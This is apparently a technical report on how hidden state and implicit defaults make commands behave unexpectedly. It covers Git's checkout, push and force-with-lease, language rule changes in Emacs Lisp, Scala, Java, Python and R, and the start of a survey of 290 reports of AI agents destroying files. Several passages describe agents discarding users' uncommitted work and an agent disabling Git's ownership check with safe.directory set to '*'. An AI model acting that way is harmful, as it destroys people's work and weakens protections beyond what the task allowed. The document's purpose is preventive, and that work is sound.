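An agent can still be wrong about what a command will do if it doesn't read the file that holds the state. The tools that Yang and colleagues describe record which project is current, and a command that omits the project's name would depend on that record, much as `rm -rf build` depends on the current directory. The tools also accept a project's path in the command, which removes this dependence. Undo can restore an earlier version of a project, but not a file elsewhere on the disk that the agent overwrote when it exported the result.

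## How Git's commands depend on the state of the repository

A shell loses its variables and working directory when it exits, but Git keeps its state on disk. Even if an agent runs every command in a fresh shell, `git push` can behave differently from one run to the next because somebody has switched branches or changed a setting.

Git is the program most software teams use to record and share changes to their code. It stores a project's history in a repository as commits. Each commit is a snapshot of the whole project, with a link to the commit before it. A branch is a name that points to a commit and moves forward when the user adds a commit to it. `HEAD` marks the current position, normally a branch. The working files are the files the user edits, and the index, or staging area, holds the versions that will go into the next commit.

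Most teams also keep a shared copy of the repository on a server. This copy is called a remote and is usually named `origin`. The local repository records where each of the server's branches was at the last contact, under names such as `origin/main`. That record can be hours or days out of date.

### What "git checkout foo" can mean

`git checkout` can either switch to another branch or restore an earlier version of a file. According to Git's manual, when the command contains only a name, Git "tries to guess" which of these the user wants. The result depends on what the repository contains under that name.

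| What has the name `foo` | What `git checkout foo` does | Edits that nobody has staged or committed |
|---|---|---|
| A local branch | Switches to it | Git keeps them, or refuses to switch if it would have to overwrite them |
| Only a branch on one remote | Creates a local branch `foo` from it and switches to that | The same |
| Only a file | Replaces the file with the version in the index | Git discards the edits to `foo` |
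| A local branch and a file | Switches to the branch | As in the first row |

Only the third case destroys work. Git has no copy of an edit that nobody has staged or committed, so no Git command can bring it back. Agents have discarded people's uncommitted work in similar ways.

An agent can overwrite a user's edits by accident. Suppose Ana has spent an hour editing the files in a folder called `docs`. She asks an agent to switch to a branch, also called `docs`, that a colleague created on the server this morning. Ana last fetched from the server yesterday, so her repository has no record of the branch. When the agent runs `git checkout docs`, the name matches only the folder, so Git restores every file in it to the version in the index and Ana loses her edits.

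If her editor had fetched the new branch a minute earlier, Git would have stopped with an error, because `docs` could then mean the remote branch or the folder. Older versions would have overwritten the folder. In 2009 the developers made Git guess that a name could refer to a remote branch, a feature their commit messages call "dwim", Teitelman's term. The guess applied only if no file had the same name. Otherwise Git restored the file without a warning. Nguyễn (2018), in *checkout*, changed this after complaints, reasoning that when a command has several reasonable meanings "it's best to leave it to the user to decide". The user now has to write `git checkout docs --` for the branch or `git checkout -- docs` for the files.

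In the fourth case, an agent that wants to restore the file `foo` may switch to the branch `foo` instead. Git's commands normally stop if a name could be either a commit or a file, but Nguyễn (2016), in *checkout.txt*, documents an exception for `checkout`, because people use it so often to switch branches. After the switch, the file still has its edits, and the agent's next commit will go to the wrong branch.

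### The split into "switch" and "restore"

In 2019 the developers added two commands that split the work of `checkout`. `git switch` only changes branches, and `git restore` only restores files. If there is no branch called `docs`, `git switch docs` fails and leaves Ana's folder unchanged. `git restore docs` still discards her edits, but an agent trying to change branches has no reason to run it.

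`git switch` also makes it harder to detach `HEAD` from a branch by accident. If `v2.0` is a tag, a fixed name for an old commit, `git checkout v2.0` attaches `HEAD` directly to that commit instead of to a branch. Any commits the user then adds belong to no branch, and after the user switches away, Git will eventually delete them unless the user finds and names them. This state is called a detached HEAD, and `git switch` enters it only if the command includes `--detach`.

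The new command still guesses about remote branches. Nguyễn, in *switch*, defends this because the guess rarely comes into play, Git reports the new branch clearly, and the user can delete it. A detached HEAD, by contrast, is easy to get into and confusing to get out of. This reasoning is close to the rule of weighing the loss from a wrong guess against the trouble of asking. An agent can prevent the guess with `--no-guess`, which also overrides any setting that changes the default.

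The developers marked both commands as experimental so that they could fix serious flaws. Baerts, who proposed removing the label in 2024, quotes the original plan to keep it for "one or two releases". Git 2.51 finally removed it in August 2025. In *builtin*, Hamano (2025) agreed that the commands could no longer change, but was not happy about it. The developers had hoped for vast improvements but had achieved little after years, and people had come to rely on the commands as they were. Hamano called the attempt to leave room for improvement "a clearly failed experiment", but did not include the split itself in that judgement.

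`git checkout` still works, and it appears in years of scripts and forum answers, so models will probably keep using it. A harness could reject it with a message that names the two newer commands, `git switch` and `git restore`.

### What "git push" sends

`git push` sends commits from the local repository to a remote. When the command names no branch, Git checks the settings for that remote and then the `push.default` setting to determine what to push.

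Suppose Ana has three branches that also exist on the server. She is on `feature`, which is finished. Her `redesign` branch is half finished, and her `main` is ten commits behind the server's version. The upstream of `feature`, meaning the remote branch Git uses by default when it exchanges commits, is the server's `main`. Unless another setting changes the outcome, she gets one of these results.

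| `push.default` | What `git push` does |
|---|---|
| `nothing` | Stops with an error |
| `simple` | Stops with an error, because the upstream has a different name |
| `current` | Updates `feature` on the server |
| `upstream` | Tries to update `main` on the server with the commits from `feature` |
| `matching` | Tries to update all three branches |

Until version 2.0, released in 2014, the default was `matching`. Git's manual gives two main objections to it. People often finish one branch while others are not ready, and `matching` sends the unfinished ones too. It is also unsuitable for a shared repository, where other people may update a branch that the user has not touched for weeks. The user's outdated copy then causes an error, as `main` would here. With `--force`, which turns off Git's checks, Git would instead move the server's `main` back ten commits and drop other people's work from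 it.

Git 2.0 made `simple` the default mode for `git push`. In this mode, Git pushes only the current branch, and only to a branch with the same name. If the user is pushing to the remote they fetch from, the current branch's upstream must also have that name. The manual calls `simple` the safest choice for beginners. The commit that made the change, Git's *push*, adds that "stale web sites may still say" that `matching` is the default. Language models have learned from such websites, so an agent may expect `git push` to use `matching`.

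The manual recommends setting `push.default` to `nothing` mainly for people who want to avoid mistakes by always being explicit, but the setting also suits agents. If the harness uses it, a `git push` that doesn't name a branch normally produces an error, and the agent has to name one.

Even when a command names a branch, its effect can depend on the configuration. In `git push origin feature`, the settings for `origin` can direct `feature` to a branch with another name. The full form, `git push origin refs/heads/feature:refs/heads/feature`, specifies both the local and remote branches. But the configuration also defines `origin`, which can stand for one address when fetching and another when pushing, or for several at once. An agent that needs to be certain which server it will push to has to check that setting or write out the address, and even then another setting can rewrite the start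 of the address.

### Whose version is "ours"

`git pull` fetches new commits from a remote and combines them with the user's own. If both sides have new commits, Git can either merge them, which adds a commit that joins the two histories, or rebase, which makes new copies of the user's commits on top of the remote's. The `pull.rebase` setting can determine which it does. Recent versions of Git stop with an error if the histories have diverged and neither the command nor the configuration specifies a method. An agent can choose explicitly by writing `git pull --rebase` or `git pull --no-rebase`.

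Merging and rebasing usually produce the same files, but the choice matters more when both sides have changed the same lines. Suppose an agent runs `git pull`, gets a conflict in `notes.txt`, and runs `git checkout --ours notes.txt` to keep its own version. This works after a merge, but during a rebase it gives the colleague's version, because Git is then applying the agent's commits to the remote's history and treats that history as "ours". The agent then loses its own changes because of a setting it may never have read.

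Rebasing can also make an ordinary push fail. The new copies are different commits from the originals, and Git accepts an ordinary push to a branch only if the new version contains every commit in the old one. If the originals were already on the server, the agent has to force the push.

### The lease and the background fetch

`git push --force` replaces the server's branch even if a colleague has added commits in the meantime. `git push --force-with-lease` replaces it only if it still points to the commit the user expects, just as "Set the count to 12 if it is now 10" changes a stock count only if it is still 10.

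The full form of the command includes the expected commit, as in `--force-with-lease=feature:A`, where `A` stands for the commit's identifier. The short form leaves it out, and Git uses the local record, `origin/feature`, instead. Any fetch from the server can change that record.

| Event | `feature` on the server | Local record, `origin/feature` |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches, then starts to rewrite its commits | A | A |
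| A colleague adds commit B | B | A |
| Ana's editor fetches in the background | B | B |
| The agent runs `git push --force-with-lease` | The agent's version, without B | The agent's version |

Without the background fetch, Git would have expected A, found B, and rejected the push. After the fetch, it expects B and finds B, so the check passes and the push removes the colleague's commit, which the agent has never seen, from the branch. The full form would have correctly rejected the push.

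*Tools that do an automatic fetch defeat "git push --force-with-lease"* (McCutchen, 2017) reported that the editor Visual Studio Code fetched every three minutes by default, so the short form gave little more protection than `--force`. In a reply on the Git mailing list, Hamano described automatic fetching and `--force-with-lease` as incompatible and suggested that the people who wanted automatic fetching might not have thought it through. The manual now warns that a background process that fetches "trivially" defeats the protection, and it still describes every form except the full one as experimental.

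Git later added `--force-if-includes`, which makes the short form stricter. It allows the push only if the local branch has, at some point in its recorded history, included the commit that `origin/feature` points to. This would have blocked the push that was missing commit B, but not if the agent had merged B and then dropped it while rewriting the branch. The option has no effect when the command specifies an expected commit.

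The full form protects the colleague only if the agent recorded the expected value when it last looked at the work it is replacing. An agent might write `--force-with-lease=feature:$(git rev-parse origin/feature)`, where `git rev-parse` prints the commit that a name points to. The shell looks up that commit just before the push, after any background fetch, so this protects no better than the short form. The manual suggests creating a tag at the starting commit before rewriting anything, and using it as the expected value. The tag also stays in the repository when the harness shortens the agent's conversation.

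The full form also fails safely when a variable is empty, which is what caused the Steam deletion. If an agent writes `--force-with-lease=feature:$BASE` and `BASE` is empty, Git takes the empty value to mean that the branch must not exist yet. The branch does exist, so Git rejects the push. Adding `--force` to the same command turns this protection off.

### Commands for people and commands for scripts

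*What's Wrong with Git?* (Perez De Rosso and Jackson, 2013) quotes Chacon's explanation that Git began as a set of low-level commands that people chained together in scripts. Developers call these commands "plumbing" and the friendlier ones built on them, such as `checkout` and `push`, "porcelain". Plumbing commands change little from version to version because scripts depend on them. Porcelain output is meant for people and can vary with the version, the language and the user's settings.

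An agent should generally inspect a repository with commands whose output format is stable. `git rev-parse HEAD` prints only the identifier of the current commit. `git status --porcelain` prints a short code for each changed file, in a format meant for scripts that stays the same between versions. `git push --porcelain` prints one line for each branch, with the full names of the source and destination refs and a symbol that shows whether Git updated, forced or rejected it. Adding `--dry-run` makes Git go through the push without sending the updates, so the agent can see beforehand that the `matching` setting would update three branches.

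Plumbing is a more doubtful choice for making changes. `git update-ref`, which moves a branch to another commit, usefully accepts the branch's expected old position as an argument. But it will move a branch backwards without warning, and it leaves the working files as they were, so they no longer match the branch. The everyday commands include checks that plumbing leaves out, so an agent will usually do better with `switch`, `restore` and `push`, with every name written in full.

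### Gitless

Santiago Perez De Rosso and Daniel Jackson, computer scientists at MIT, suspected that Git was difficult because of its underlying concepts, not just the wording of its commands. In a 2013 paper, they considered judging Git by consistency, meaning that an action should behave similarly regardless of its arguments or the state of the system. They found Git "rife with surprising inconsistencies", but set the criterion aside because they considered it a user interface issue. Their work is therefore relevant to hidden state only where a confusing concept also makes a command's effect hard to predict.

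*Purposes, Concepts, Misfits, and a Redesign of Git* (Perez De Rosso and Jackson, 2016) sets out a fuller theory. A concept is something a user has to understand to use a program, such as a branch or a commit. Each concept should serve exactly one purpose, each purpose should have exactly one concept, and concepts should not interfere with each other. A misfit occurs when a concept works as designed but doesn't give people what they need.

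Perez De Rosso and Jackson described seven misfits in Git. In one, a user stages a new file, edits it and commits, but the commit leaves out the edit made after staging. In another, a user can't switch branches with unfinished edits because all branches share one set of working files. Git's remedy is to put the unfinished edits in a separate store called the stash, which Perez De Rosso and Jackson regard as a patch for a flaw in the design of branches.

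To see whether other people had these problems, they read about 2,400 popular Stack Overflow questions about Git and matched 41 of them to a misfit. They counted a question only if it clearly showed the problem, so 41 is probably too low. Still, it is under 2% of the questions, which suggests that the misfits do confuse people but that much of the confusion about Git has other causes.

Their redesign, Gitless, has no staging area, no stash and no detached HEAD. Each branch keeps its own working files, so a user can leave a branch in any condition and find it unchanged later. In August 2015, they asked 11 people from a mailing list at their laboratory to do the same six tasks in Git and in Gitless, at least a day apart and in random order. The participants had all used Git. They were new to Gitless and got a three-minute introduction to it.

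| Task | Succeeded with Git, of 11 | Succeeded with Gitless, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a file, edit it again and commit everything | 9 | 11 |
| Start a feature on a new branch | 10 | 7 |
| Put unfinished work aside to fix a bug | 8 | 9 |
| Go back to two unfinished features | 6 | 7 |
| Leave a conflict half resolved to fix another bug | 6 | 10 |
| Undo a commit | 7 | 9 |

People did better with Gitless on five of the six tasks, but most of the differences were only one or two people. The difference was clearest on the task with the half-resolved conflict, which people also finished significantly faster with Gitless. They also found Gitless less frustrating, rating it 2.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.7 for Git. When asked whether they would keep using Gitless, they averaged 4.5, barely above neutral.

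The fourth task made it easy to make a kind of mistake that matters for agents. Participants who had used the stash now had two sets of edits in it and needed the older one first, but `git stash pop` restores the newest set unless the command specifies another. One participant restored the wrong set, noticed, and recovered. Four others never restored their edits and committed incomplete work.

Gitless did worse on the second task. Four people created a branch with `gl branch -c` and, out of habit from Git, assumed that this also switched to it, as `git checkout -b` does. They then did all their work on the main branch. The command was valid and did what its documentation described. A model that has read a great deal about Git and very little about a replacement could easily make the same mistake, so a cleaner design may do worse than a familiar one until the model has seen enough of it.

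Perez De Rosso and Jackson don't claim that Gitless is a better system than Git overall. They designed the tasks around the misfits they had set out to fix, all the participants had links to computer science at MIT, and nobody used Gitless on a large project during the study.

### The case for Git's design

Several participants who liked Gitless said they would miss parts of Git. One relied heavily on the staging area and Git's tools for rewriting history, and "would not be willing to part with either". The staging area lets a programmer divide edits into separate commits that a colleague can review one at a time. Perez De Rosso and Jackson found that experienced users were often defensive about Git. This may be partly habit, but these users also do things with Git that beginners never attempt.

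Git's short commands are also convenient. Someone working on one branch with one remote can type `git push` each time and get what they want. Under the `simple` setting, if the local and upstream branch names don't match, Git gives an error instead of choosing one. Similarly, when a command is mistyped, Git by default suggests a correction but doesn't run it.

Git names commits in a way that is close to what explicit invocation requires. It computes each commit's identifier from the commit's contents, including its links to earlier commits. A full identifier therefore refers to the same snapshot in every copy of the repository, whereas an absolute path can refer to different files on different machines. Git also keeps a local log of which commits `HEAD` and the branches have pointed to, so a user can usually recover a commit after a bad rebase or a deleted branch, until Git clears out old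 data.

These protections cover only committed work. Before an agent runs a command that might overwrite working files, it can commit the unfinished edits to a temporary branch. This is safer than stashing them, because a branch has its own name, while the top stash entry depends on what was stashed last. The agent has to remember that it is now on the temporary branch. Ana may also not want her half-finished edits in a commit, so the agent should tell her about the commit.

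### Settings that come with a repository

When someone runs a Git command, Git looks for a repository in the current directory and then in each directory above it, and reads its configuration. Some settings name programs for Git to run, so configuration from a stranger's repository is untrusted input, just as a stranger's program would be. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, because the repository's owner chooses the program but Git runs it with the permissions of whoever ran the command.

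GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) described how this could harm people who share a computer. One user could put a repository in a shared folder above where another was working, and the second user's Git would apply its settings. A comment in the bug tracker of Red Hat (2022), which makes a version of Linux, pointed out that the victim might not have to type a Git command. Some people's shells show the current branch in the prompt, so the shell runs Git as soon as they enter the folder.

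Since April 2022, Git has checked who owns a repository before using it. If somebody else owns it, Git stops with an error unless the user has listed the folder in the `safe.directory` setting. Git ignores that setting in the repository's own configuration, so the owner can't mark the repository as safe for other users. A release that July extended the check from the working files to the directory where Git keeps its data (Openwall, 2022).

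The check covers only ownership. If an agent downloads and unpacks an archive of a whole repository, including its configuration, the files will normally belong to the agent's account and pass. An ordinary `git clone` is safer in this respect because it writes a new configuration instead of copying the original.

Git's ownership check can also block an agent when nothing is wrong. Harnesses often run agents in a container, an isolated environment where the project's files may appear to belong to another account. Git then refuses to work, and the agent may respond by setting `safe.directory` to `*`, which turns the check off for every repository that account uses. Adding only the project's full path to `safe.directory` fixes the same error and keeps the check on for all other repositories.

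## What happened when programming languages made implicit rules explicit

Git's developers changed the default for `git push` in a single release, and the change affected one command. Changing how a programming language fills in what programmers leave out can alter the result of any program written in it. Language developers tend to argue about such changes in public for years, so there is a good record of what the old rule broke, what replaced it and what drawbacks the replacement had.

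### How a caller can change a function's result

A function is a named piece of a program that other pieces can call. If a function uses a variable it doesn't define, the language needs a rule for finding the value. Under lexical scope, the value comes from the code around the function's definition. Under dynamic scope, it comes from the function that most recently set a variable of that name and is still running, which may be the caller.

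Here is a short program in simplified notation:

```
rate = 10
function tax(price): return price * rate / 100
function total(price):
    local rate = 50
    return price + tax(price) + rate
```

The first line sets a tax rate of 10%. Whoever wrote `total` used the same name for a flat delivery rate of $50. The bill for a $200 order, `total(200)`, depends on the scope rule.

| Rule | Rate that `tax` uses | Tax | Total |
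|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical scope | 10, from the first line | $20 | $270 |
| Dynamic scope | 50, from `total` | $100 | $350 |

Under dynamic scope, the customer pays 50% tax and the program reports no error. A programmer who tests `tax(200)` on its own gets the correct $20. Renaming the variable in `total` to `delivery` would change the bill, although a local variable's name should not affect the result.

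Most modern languages use lexical scope, but Bash still uses dynamic scope, even for variables that a function declares with `local`. An agent that writes shell functions can therefore make this mistake.

### Emacs Lisp's long move to lexical scope

Emacs is a text editor that users can reprogram in its own language, Emacs Lisp. Emacs's author, Richard Stallman, chose dynamic scope for the language in the mid-1980s, when the two leading new versions of Lisp were moving to lexical scope. Monnier and Sperber (2020) explain in *Evolution of Emacs Lisp* that he did so because Emacs keeps its settings in variables and code often has to change a setting temporarily.

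One such variable, `default-directory`, determines where an external command runs. A function in Emacs's file manager can set it to the folder the user is looking at and then run the command. Every function called during that block of code gets the new value, and Emacs restores the old one when the block ends. As with Sellen's held pedal, nobody has to remember to switch back. Without dynamic scope, programmers would have to pass each setting from function to function, and adding a setting would mean changing many functions.

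The drawback was accidental capture, as with `rate`. Programmers avoided most collisions by starting the names of global variables with the name of their package. Collisions could still occur when one function received another as an argument. Monnier and Sperber describe code that uses a library function, `cl-every`, to check that every element of one list also appears in another, called `lst`. If `cl-every` uses the name `lst` internally, the check runs against the wrong list. The programmer would have to read the library's code to find this out.

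When the Emacs developers were ready to change the rule from dynamic to lexical scope, most pieces of code gave the same result under either rule, but most packages seemed to rely on dynamic scope somewhere, and it wasn't clear how to find those places. Emacs 24.1, released in 2012, therefore supported both rules. A file whose first line contains `lexical-binding: t` uses lexical scope for ordinary variables, and other files keep dynamic scope. Settings such as `default-directory` stay dynamic in both, and functions from the two kinds of file can call each other.

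The introduction went smoothly, with few incompatible changes for users, but conversion was slow. About half the well-maintained packages had switched by the time Monnier and Sperber wrote, and only a third of Emacs's own Lisp code had switched as of version 26, released in 2018.

In October 2024, Monnier proposed making lexical scope the default (*Default lexical-binding to t*, 2024). Stallman replied in March 2025 that changing the default then would cause confusion, and that Emacs should first warn people whose files don't specify a rule. The compiler already had such a warning, according to GNU's *Emacs 29 Antinews*, a joke appendix that lists version 30's new features as things users lose by going back to 29. Since Emacs 31.1, released in August 2026, ordinary users have seen warnings too. Chua told readers to either suppress the warning or update their configuration files with the line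 that specifies a rule (*2026-08-31 Emacs news*, 2026).

Adding the line everywhere isn't safe, because it can change what an old file does. Sainty (2026), in *Make "Missing `lexical-binding' cookie" functionality more user-friendly*, proposed advising people to choose lexical scope for files they expect to add to, since code they copy from elsewhere probably assumes it, and to keep dynamic scope for other people's libraries. In May 2026, he still described dynamic scope as the default for unmarked files and said that a later release might change this.

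An earlier change in Emacs Lisp suggests that offering a better alternative is not enough to make people switch. The developers introduced a new notation for code templates in 1994. People kept using the old one, so the developers added warnings in 2007 and removed the old notation in version 27.

### Values that the compiler fills in

*Implicit Parameters: Dynamic Scoping with Static Types* (Lewis et al., 2000) proposed a way to keep the convenience of dynamic scope while letting the compiler catch mistakes before the code runs. The programmer puts a question mark before the name of any variable whose value should come from the calling code, as in `?rate`. The compiler then records in the description of `tax` that it needs a `?rate`, and rejects a program that never supplies one. An ordinary local variable called `rate` doesn't affect `?rate`.

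Scala popularized a version of this idea. A Scala function can declare a parameter as implicit, which lets callers leave it out. When they do, the compiler looks for a value of the right type, first in the surrounding code and its imports, then in places associated with the type. It inserts the best candidate into the call, or reports an error if it finds none or can't choose between several. Scala also has implicit conversions, where the compiler inserts a function that converts a value to the type the code requires.

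Křikava, Miller and Vitek (2019), in *Scala Implicits Are Everywhere*, measured how much programmers use these features in public code on GitHub.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects analysed | 7,280 |
| Lines of Scala code | 18.7 million |
| Function calls | 29.6 million |
| Calls that involve implicits | 8.1 million, or about 27% |
| Projects that use implicits | 98.2% |
| Projects that define their own | 78.2% |

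Tests raise the overall share of calls that use implicits, because Scala's popular testing tools rely heavily on them. The median share was 38% in test code but about 17% in applications and libraries. Most people who use implicits also rely on definitions that somebody else wrote. Outside the standard library and the testing tools, only about 19% of implicit conversions used a definition from the same project.

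### The case for implicits

Křikava and colleagues include a small program that adds two numbers using background tasks. Each step needs a thread pool, the set of workers that carry out the tasks. The explicit version passes the pool to four calls. In the implicit version, the programmer declares the pool once and the calls contain only what differs between them, which makes it easier to see what the program is for.

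Repetition also makes errors more likely. A programmer who passes the same pool by hand to 200 calls may pass the wrong pool to one of them, and a reviewer could easily miss it. With an implicit parameter, all the calls in that part of the program use the same pool, and the programmer can replace it by changing one line.

DWIM guessed from similar spelling, whereas the compiler follows published rules, chooses by type, and stops if two candidates are equally good. It also does this before the program runs, when a mistake has not yet deleted or sent anything. Library authors can write the error message for a missing value and include the import that would supply it.

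Some libraries use implicit parameters purely as checks, which give the caller a guarantee without any extra code. Scala's `flatten` function, which joins a list of lists into one list, has an implicit parameter that the compiler can fill only if the elements are lists. Finagle, a networking library, uses one to make the compiler reject code that builds an object without a required field.

### Where Scala's rules went wrong

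Checking the type doesn't ensure that the compiler picks the value the programmer intended. In one of the study's examples, a line of code returns 1. Adding an import above it makes the same line return 2, because the import brings in another conversion that takes priority over the one used before. Both versions are valid, so the compiler reports nothing. Adding an unrelated variable with the same name as the imported conversion then changes the result back to 1.

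In another example, a programmer checks whether a deck contains the card `1`, expecting the compiler to convert the number into the ace of clubs. But the deck is a list, and Scala also treats a list as a function that takes a position and returns the element there, so the compiler uses the deck itself to convert the number. The deck has only one card, at position 0, so the program crashes when it looks up position 1. To understand why, the programmer has to know several layers of Scala's type system.

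The study counted uses of implicit rules, so it can't show how often those rules cause mistakes. It covers 15% of the public Scala code on GitHub and leaves out projects that the researchers couldn't compile. The nearest figure for mistakes is from JavaScript, which converts values automatically while a program runs. According to Křikava and colleagues, a 2015 study by Pradel and Sen classed more than 98% of those conversions as harmless. That's a point in favour of implicit rules, although a program that makes thousands of conversions could still make some that aren't harmless.

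Programmers seem to have moved away from one of the riskier features. Scala once converted its collections to Java's and back without any sign in the code, even though the two languages have different rules for when collections are equal. In the study, 10% of projects used these conversions, while 22% used the replacements `asJava` and `asScala`, which programmers must write out. Some projects used both.

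Showing programmers the values a compiler inserts helps only if the display is accurate. The code editor IntelliJ can show these values, but it predicts them using its own version of the rules, which often differs from the compiler's. A harness that predicts a command's effects with separate code could mislead an agent in the same way.

Křikava and colleagues advised language designers to limit what implicits can do, and in particular not to let the names of implicit values affect which one the compiler picks. Scala 3, released in 2021, kept implicit parameters but made them easier to see. Programmers declare a value with `given` and a parameter with `using`, instead of using `implicit` for several features. Importing everything in a module with `import O.*` no longer brings in `given` values. Programmers must import those with `import O.given`, so a general import can no longer change a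 result by silently bringing in a new-style conversion. Callers who supply the value by hand must also write `using`.

The new compiler still accepted most of the old notation because removing it would have broken existing code, which is also why Emacs kept dynamic scope. Křikava and colleagues had estimated that removing just one kind of conversion, between types defined elsewhere, would break 1,200 of the projects they studied, or 16%.

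### Text that changes from one computer to another

A text file contains only bytes, and an encoding is the rule for turning them into characters. UTF-8, the usual encoding today, stores `é` as two bytes. Windows-1252, an older Windows encoding, uses one byte for every character, so a program that reads a UTF-8 file as Windows-1252 turns `Café` into `CafÃ©`. The program normally reports no error, because nearly every byte stands for some character in Windows-1252.

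For more than 20 years, a Java program that didn't name an encoding used one that Java chose at startup from the operating system and the user's language settings. *JEP 400* (Bateman and Sato, 2017), the proposal to change this, gives the example of a line of code that reads a Japanese greeting correctly on a Mac but turns it into nonsense on Windows. The nonsense differs depending on whether the computer is set to English or Japanese. Some newer Java functions always used UTF-8, so a single program could read the same file using two different encodings.

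Java 18 made UTF-8 the default text encoding in 2022. Bateman and Sato expected no difference on most Macs and many Linux machines. They expected most problems to affect Windows users in Asia, whose old files might be corrupted when read, without any error. Programs that already named an encoding would not change. Developers could test for problems in advance by running an older version of Java with UTF-8 as the default. Delabassee (2021), in *Quality Outreach Heads-up*, asked open-source projects to test the new version before its release. But Java didn't warn when a program relied on the default. A `COMPAT` setting restores the old behaviour.

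Some programs deliberately relied on the machine's encoding. When the proposal became public, one developer replied to OpenJDK's *New candidate JEP* on the mailing list. They liked the proposal but asked for an official way to find out the machine's encoding, because users of their server could choose it. Java 17 added one, so a program can now explicitly select whatever encoding the machine uses.

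Java also had an encoding called `default`, which meant ASCII, an old encoding for unaccented English text. Redefining `default` to mean Java's actual default encoding would have silently changed the results of a few programs. The developers instead made using the name an error, so that people would notice and choose a replacement.

### Python's warning and the four-year wait

Python had the same problem with `open('notes.txt')`, which used the machine's default encoding. Many Python programmers worked on Unix systems, where the default was normally UTF-8, and forgot that it could be anything else.

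Following PEP 597, Python 3.10 added a warning, off by default, for calls that leave out the encoding. *PEP 686* (Inada, 2022) proposed making UTF-8 the default encoding. Python's Steering Council agreed but delayed the change from version 3.13 to 3.15 to give people more time. According to Python's release notes (2026), version 3.15 came out on 9 October 2026 with UTF-8 as the default. Real Python shows that, on Windows, the same command garbles a line containing `Café` in version 3.14 but reads it correctly in version 3.15.

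In the discussion of Python's *PEP 686*, one developer reported that a colleague had rebuilt all 3,891 Python packages in Fedora, a version of Linux, with the warning turned on, and that 143 of them, about 4%, failed. Inada looked at several of the failures and found that the warning itself had caused them, because the packages' tests compared a program's output with the text they expected and the warning added extra lines. He thought that switching to UTF-8 would break fewer than 1% of the packages. Even that estimate may not be a good guide to the effect on the people most at risk, who run private scripts on Windows, often without tests.

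Such a change can cause failures with or without an error message. If Python 3.15 reads an old Windows-1252 file as UTF-8, it will usually stop with an error at the first accented letter, because the single byte that encodes the letter is rarely valid UTF-8. If it writes a UTF-8 file that an older program reads as Windows-1252, neither program reports an error. Python 3.15 has been out for only two months, so it's too early to know how much the change has broken.

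Developers of both languages considered pushing programmers to name the encoding every time, but rejected the idea. Bateman and Sato thought it would make code more verbose. Inada called it "too painful" because many programs handle only plain English text, and expected so many warnings that people would learn to ignore them. On Python's mailing list in 2021, Victor Stinner hoped that programs would make encodings very explicit instead of guessing. Someone replied that the real goal was a world where nobody has to think about encodings.

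### Numbers that R turned into categories

Until 2020, when the statistics language R loaded a table, it turned any column of text into a factor, a format for categories such as "treated" and "untreated", because the setting `stringsAsFactors` was `TRUE` by default. Statisticians often want text as categories, so the rule suited many of the tables they worked with.

Suppose a column of prices contains 10, 200, 5 and the word "unknown". Because of that word, R treated the whole column as text and made it a factor. A factor stores each category as a number, normally its place in alphabetical order (here "10", "200", "5", "unknown"). If the user then converted the column to numbers with `as.numeric`, R returned 1, 2, 3 and 4 with no error or warning, and the average of those looks like an ordinary result. If the column is left as text, the same conversion gives the three correct prices, marks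 the fourth as missing and prints a warning.

Users could change the default for a whole session, often in a startup file, so a script that worked for one person could fail for a colleague. The order of the categories also depended on the computer's language settings. Careful programmers therefore wrote `stringsAsFactors = FALSE` in every call.

R 4.0.0 changed the default for `stringsAsFactors` to `FALSE` in April 2020, about two months after the developers explained the plan on their blog. According to the release notes, a large number of packages had relied on the old behaviour and needed updating. Scripts that left out the setting produced a different kind of column without a warning. Calling `levels` on that column to get its categories returned an empty result instead of an error. Calls that stated the setting worked as before.

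### Histories without a control group

None of these rule changes was introduced in a randomized trial, so their effects are hard to separate from other causes. Emacs packages that switched to lexical scope may have fewer bugs, but they were also the ones with active maintainers. Encoding errors might have become rarer after Java 18 even without the new default, because editors and websites were also moving to UTF-8.

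Nobody counted the silent failures before or after the rules changed, either. The developers knew about complaints, but a rule that annoys people draws more complaints than one that corrupts a file without anyone noticing. The cases are also one-sided, because few people propose replacing implicit rules that work well. These histories show that an implicit rule can fail in a particular way and roughly how long it takes to replace one, but not how many errors a new rule prevented.

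The Fedora rebuild was the closest to an experiment, because it ran the same packages with one setting changed. But it measured the wrong thing, which would have been easy to miss if Inada hadn't looked at individual failures.

### Where a default comes from and when

Java, Python and R mostly replaced a poor default with a better one rather than making programmers state more. In Java and Python, the main improvement was that the default no longer came from the machine. Code can leave something out and still mean the same thing everywhere if a fixed rule or the source itself supplies the missing part.

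| Detail that the code leaves out | Where it comes from | When the language settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A variable under lexical scope | The surrounding code | Normally before running |
| A variable under dynamic scope | Whichever functions are active | While running |
| A Scala implicit | The surrounding code, imports and the type's own definitions | Before running |
| Java's old text encoding | The machine and the user's settings | At startup |
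| Python's new text encoding | A fixed rule, unless a setting overrides it | At startup |
| R's old treatment of text | A fixed rule, unless a session option overrides it | While running |

An agent can tell what a lexically scoped variable refers to by reading the file, but it has to inspect the machine to determine a machine-dependent encoding, and that encoding may be different on the computer where the program will run.

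The compiler resolves a Scala implicit before the program runs, so if a value is missing, the programmer only has to fix the code and compile again. Shell commands have no such stage, so a missing value may not show up until halfway through a job. But an early check catches only what the rules define as wrong. A compiler would accept either 10 or 50 as a tax rate, because both are numbers.

A fixed default can also change between versions. As with `git push`, a model may write code that relies on the old default, and it may lack information about which version of Python will run its program. Even in Python 3.15, someone can restore the machine's encoding by setting `PYTHONUTF8=0`. One developer in the discussion objected to using environment variables for this because they spread too easily to other programs.

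If an agent writes `open('notes.txt', encoding='utf-8')`, Python reads the file as UTF-8 regardless of the version or that setting. Inada objected to requiring this because of the burden on people, which is much smaller for a model. If the agent is wrong about the file's encoding, Python will usually stop with an error instead of returning altered text. If the agent wants the machine's encoding, it can write `encoding='locale'`, which shows a reviewer that the result still varies from machine to machine.

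## Reports of AI agents whose commands did something else

Nobody has counted AI agents' silent failures, just as nobody counted those that occurred when programming languages changed their rules. But people complain in public when an agent destroys their files, and they often include the command. One group of researchers has collected these complaints systematically, and a few later cases are detailed enough to show how the command went wrong.

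### The study of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues took 205 of their 290 reports from GitHub's bug trackers. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a US government database of security flaws (11). They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61. Popular products with public bug trackers attract more reports, so these counts don't show that the two are the least safe.

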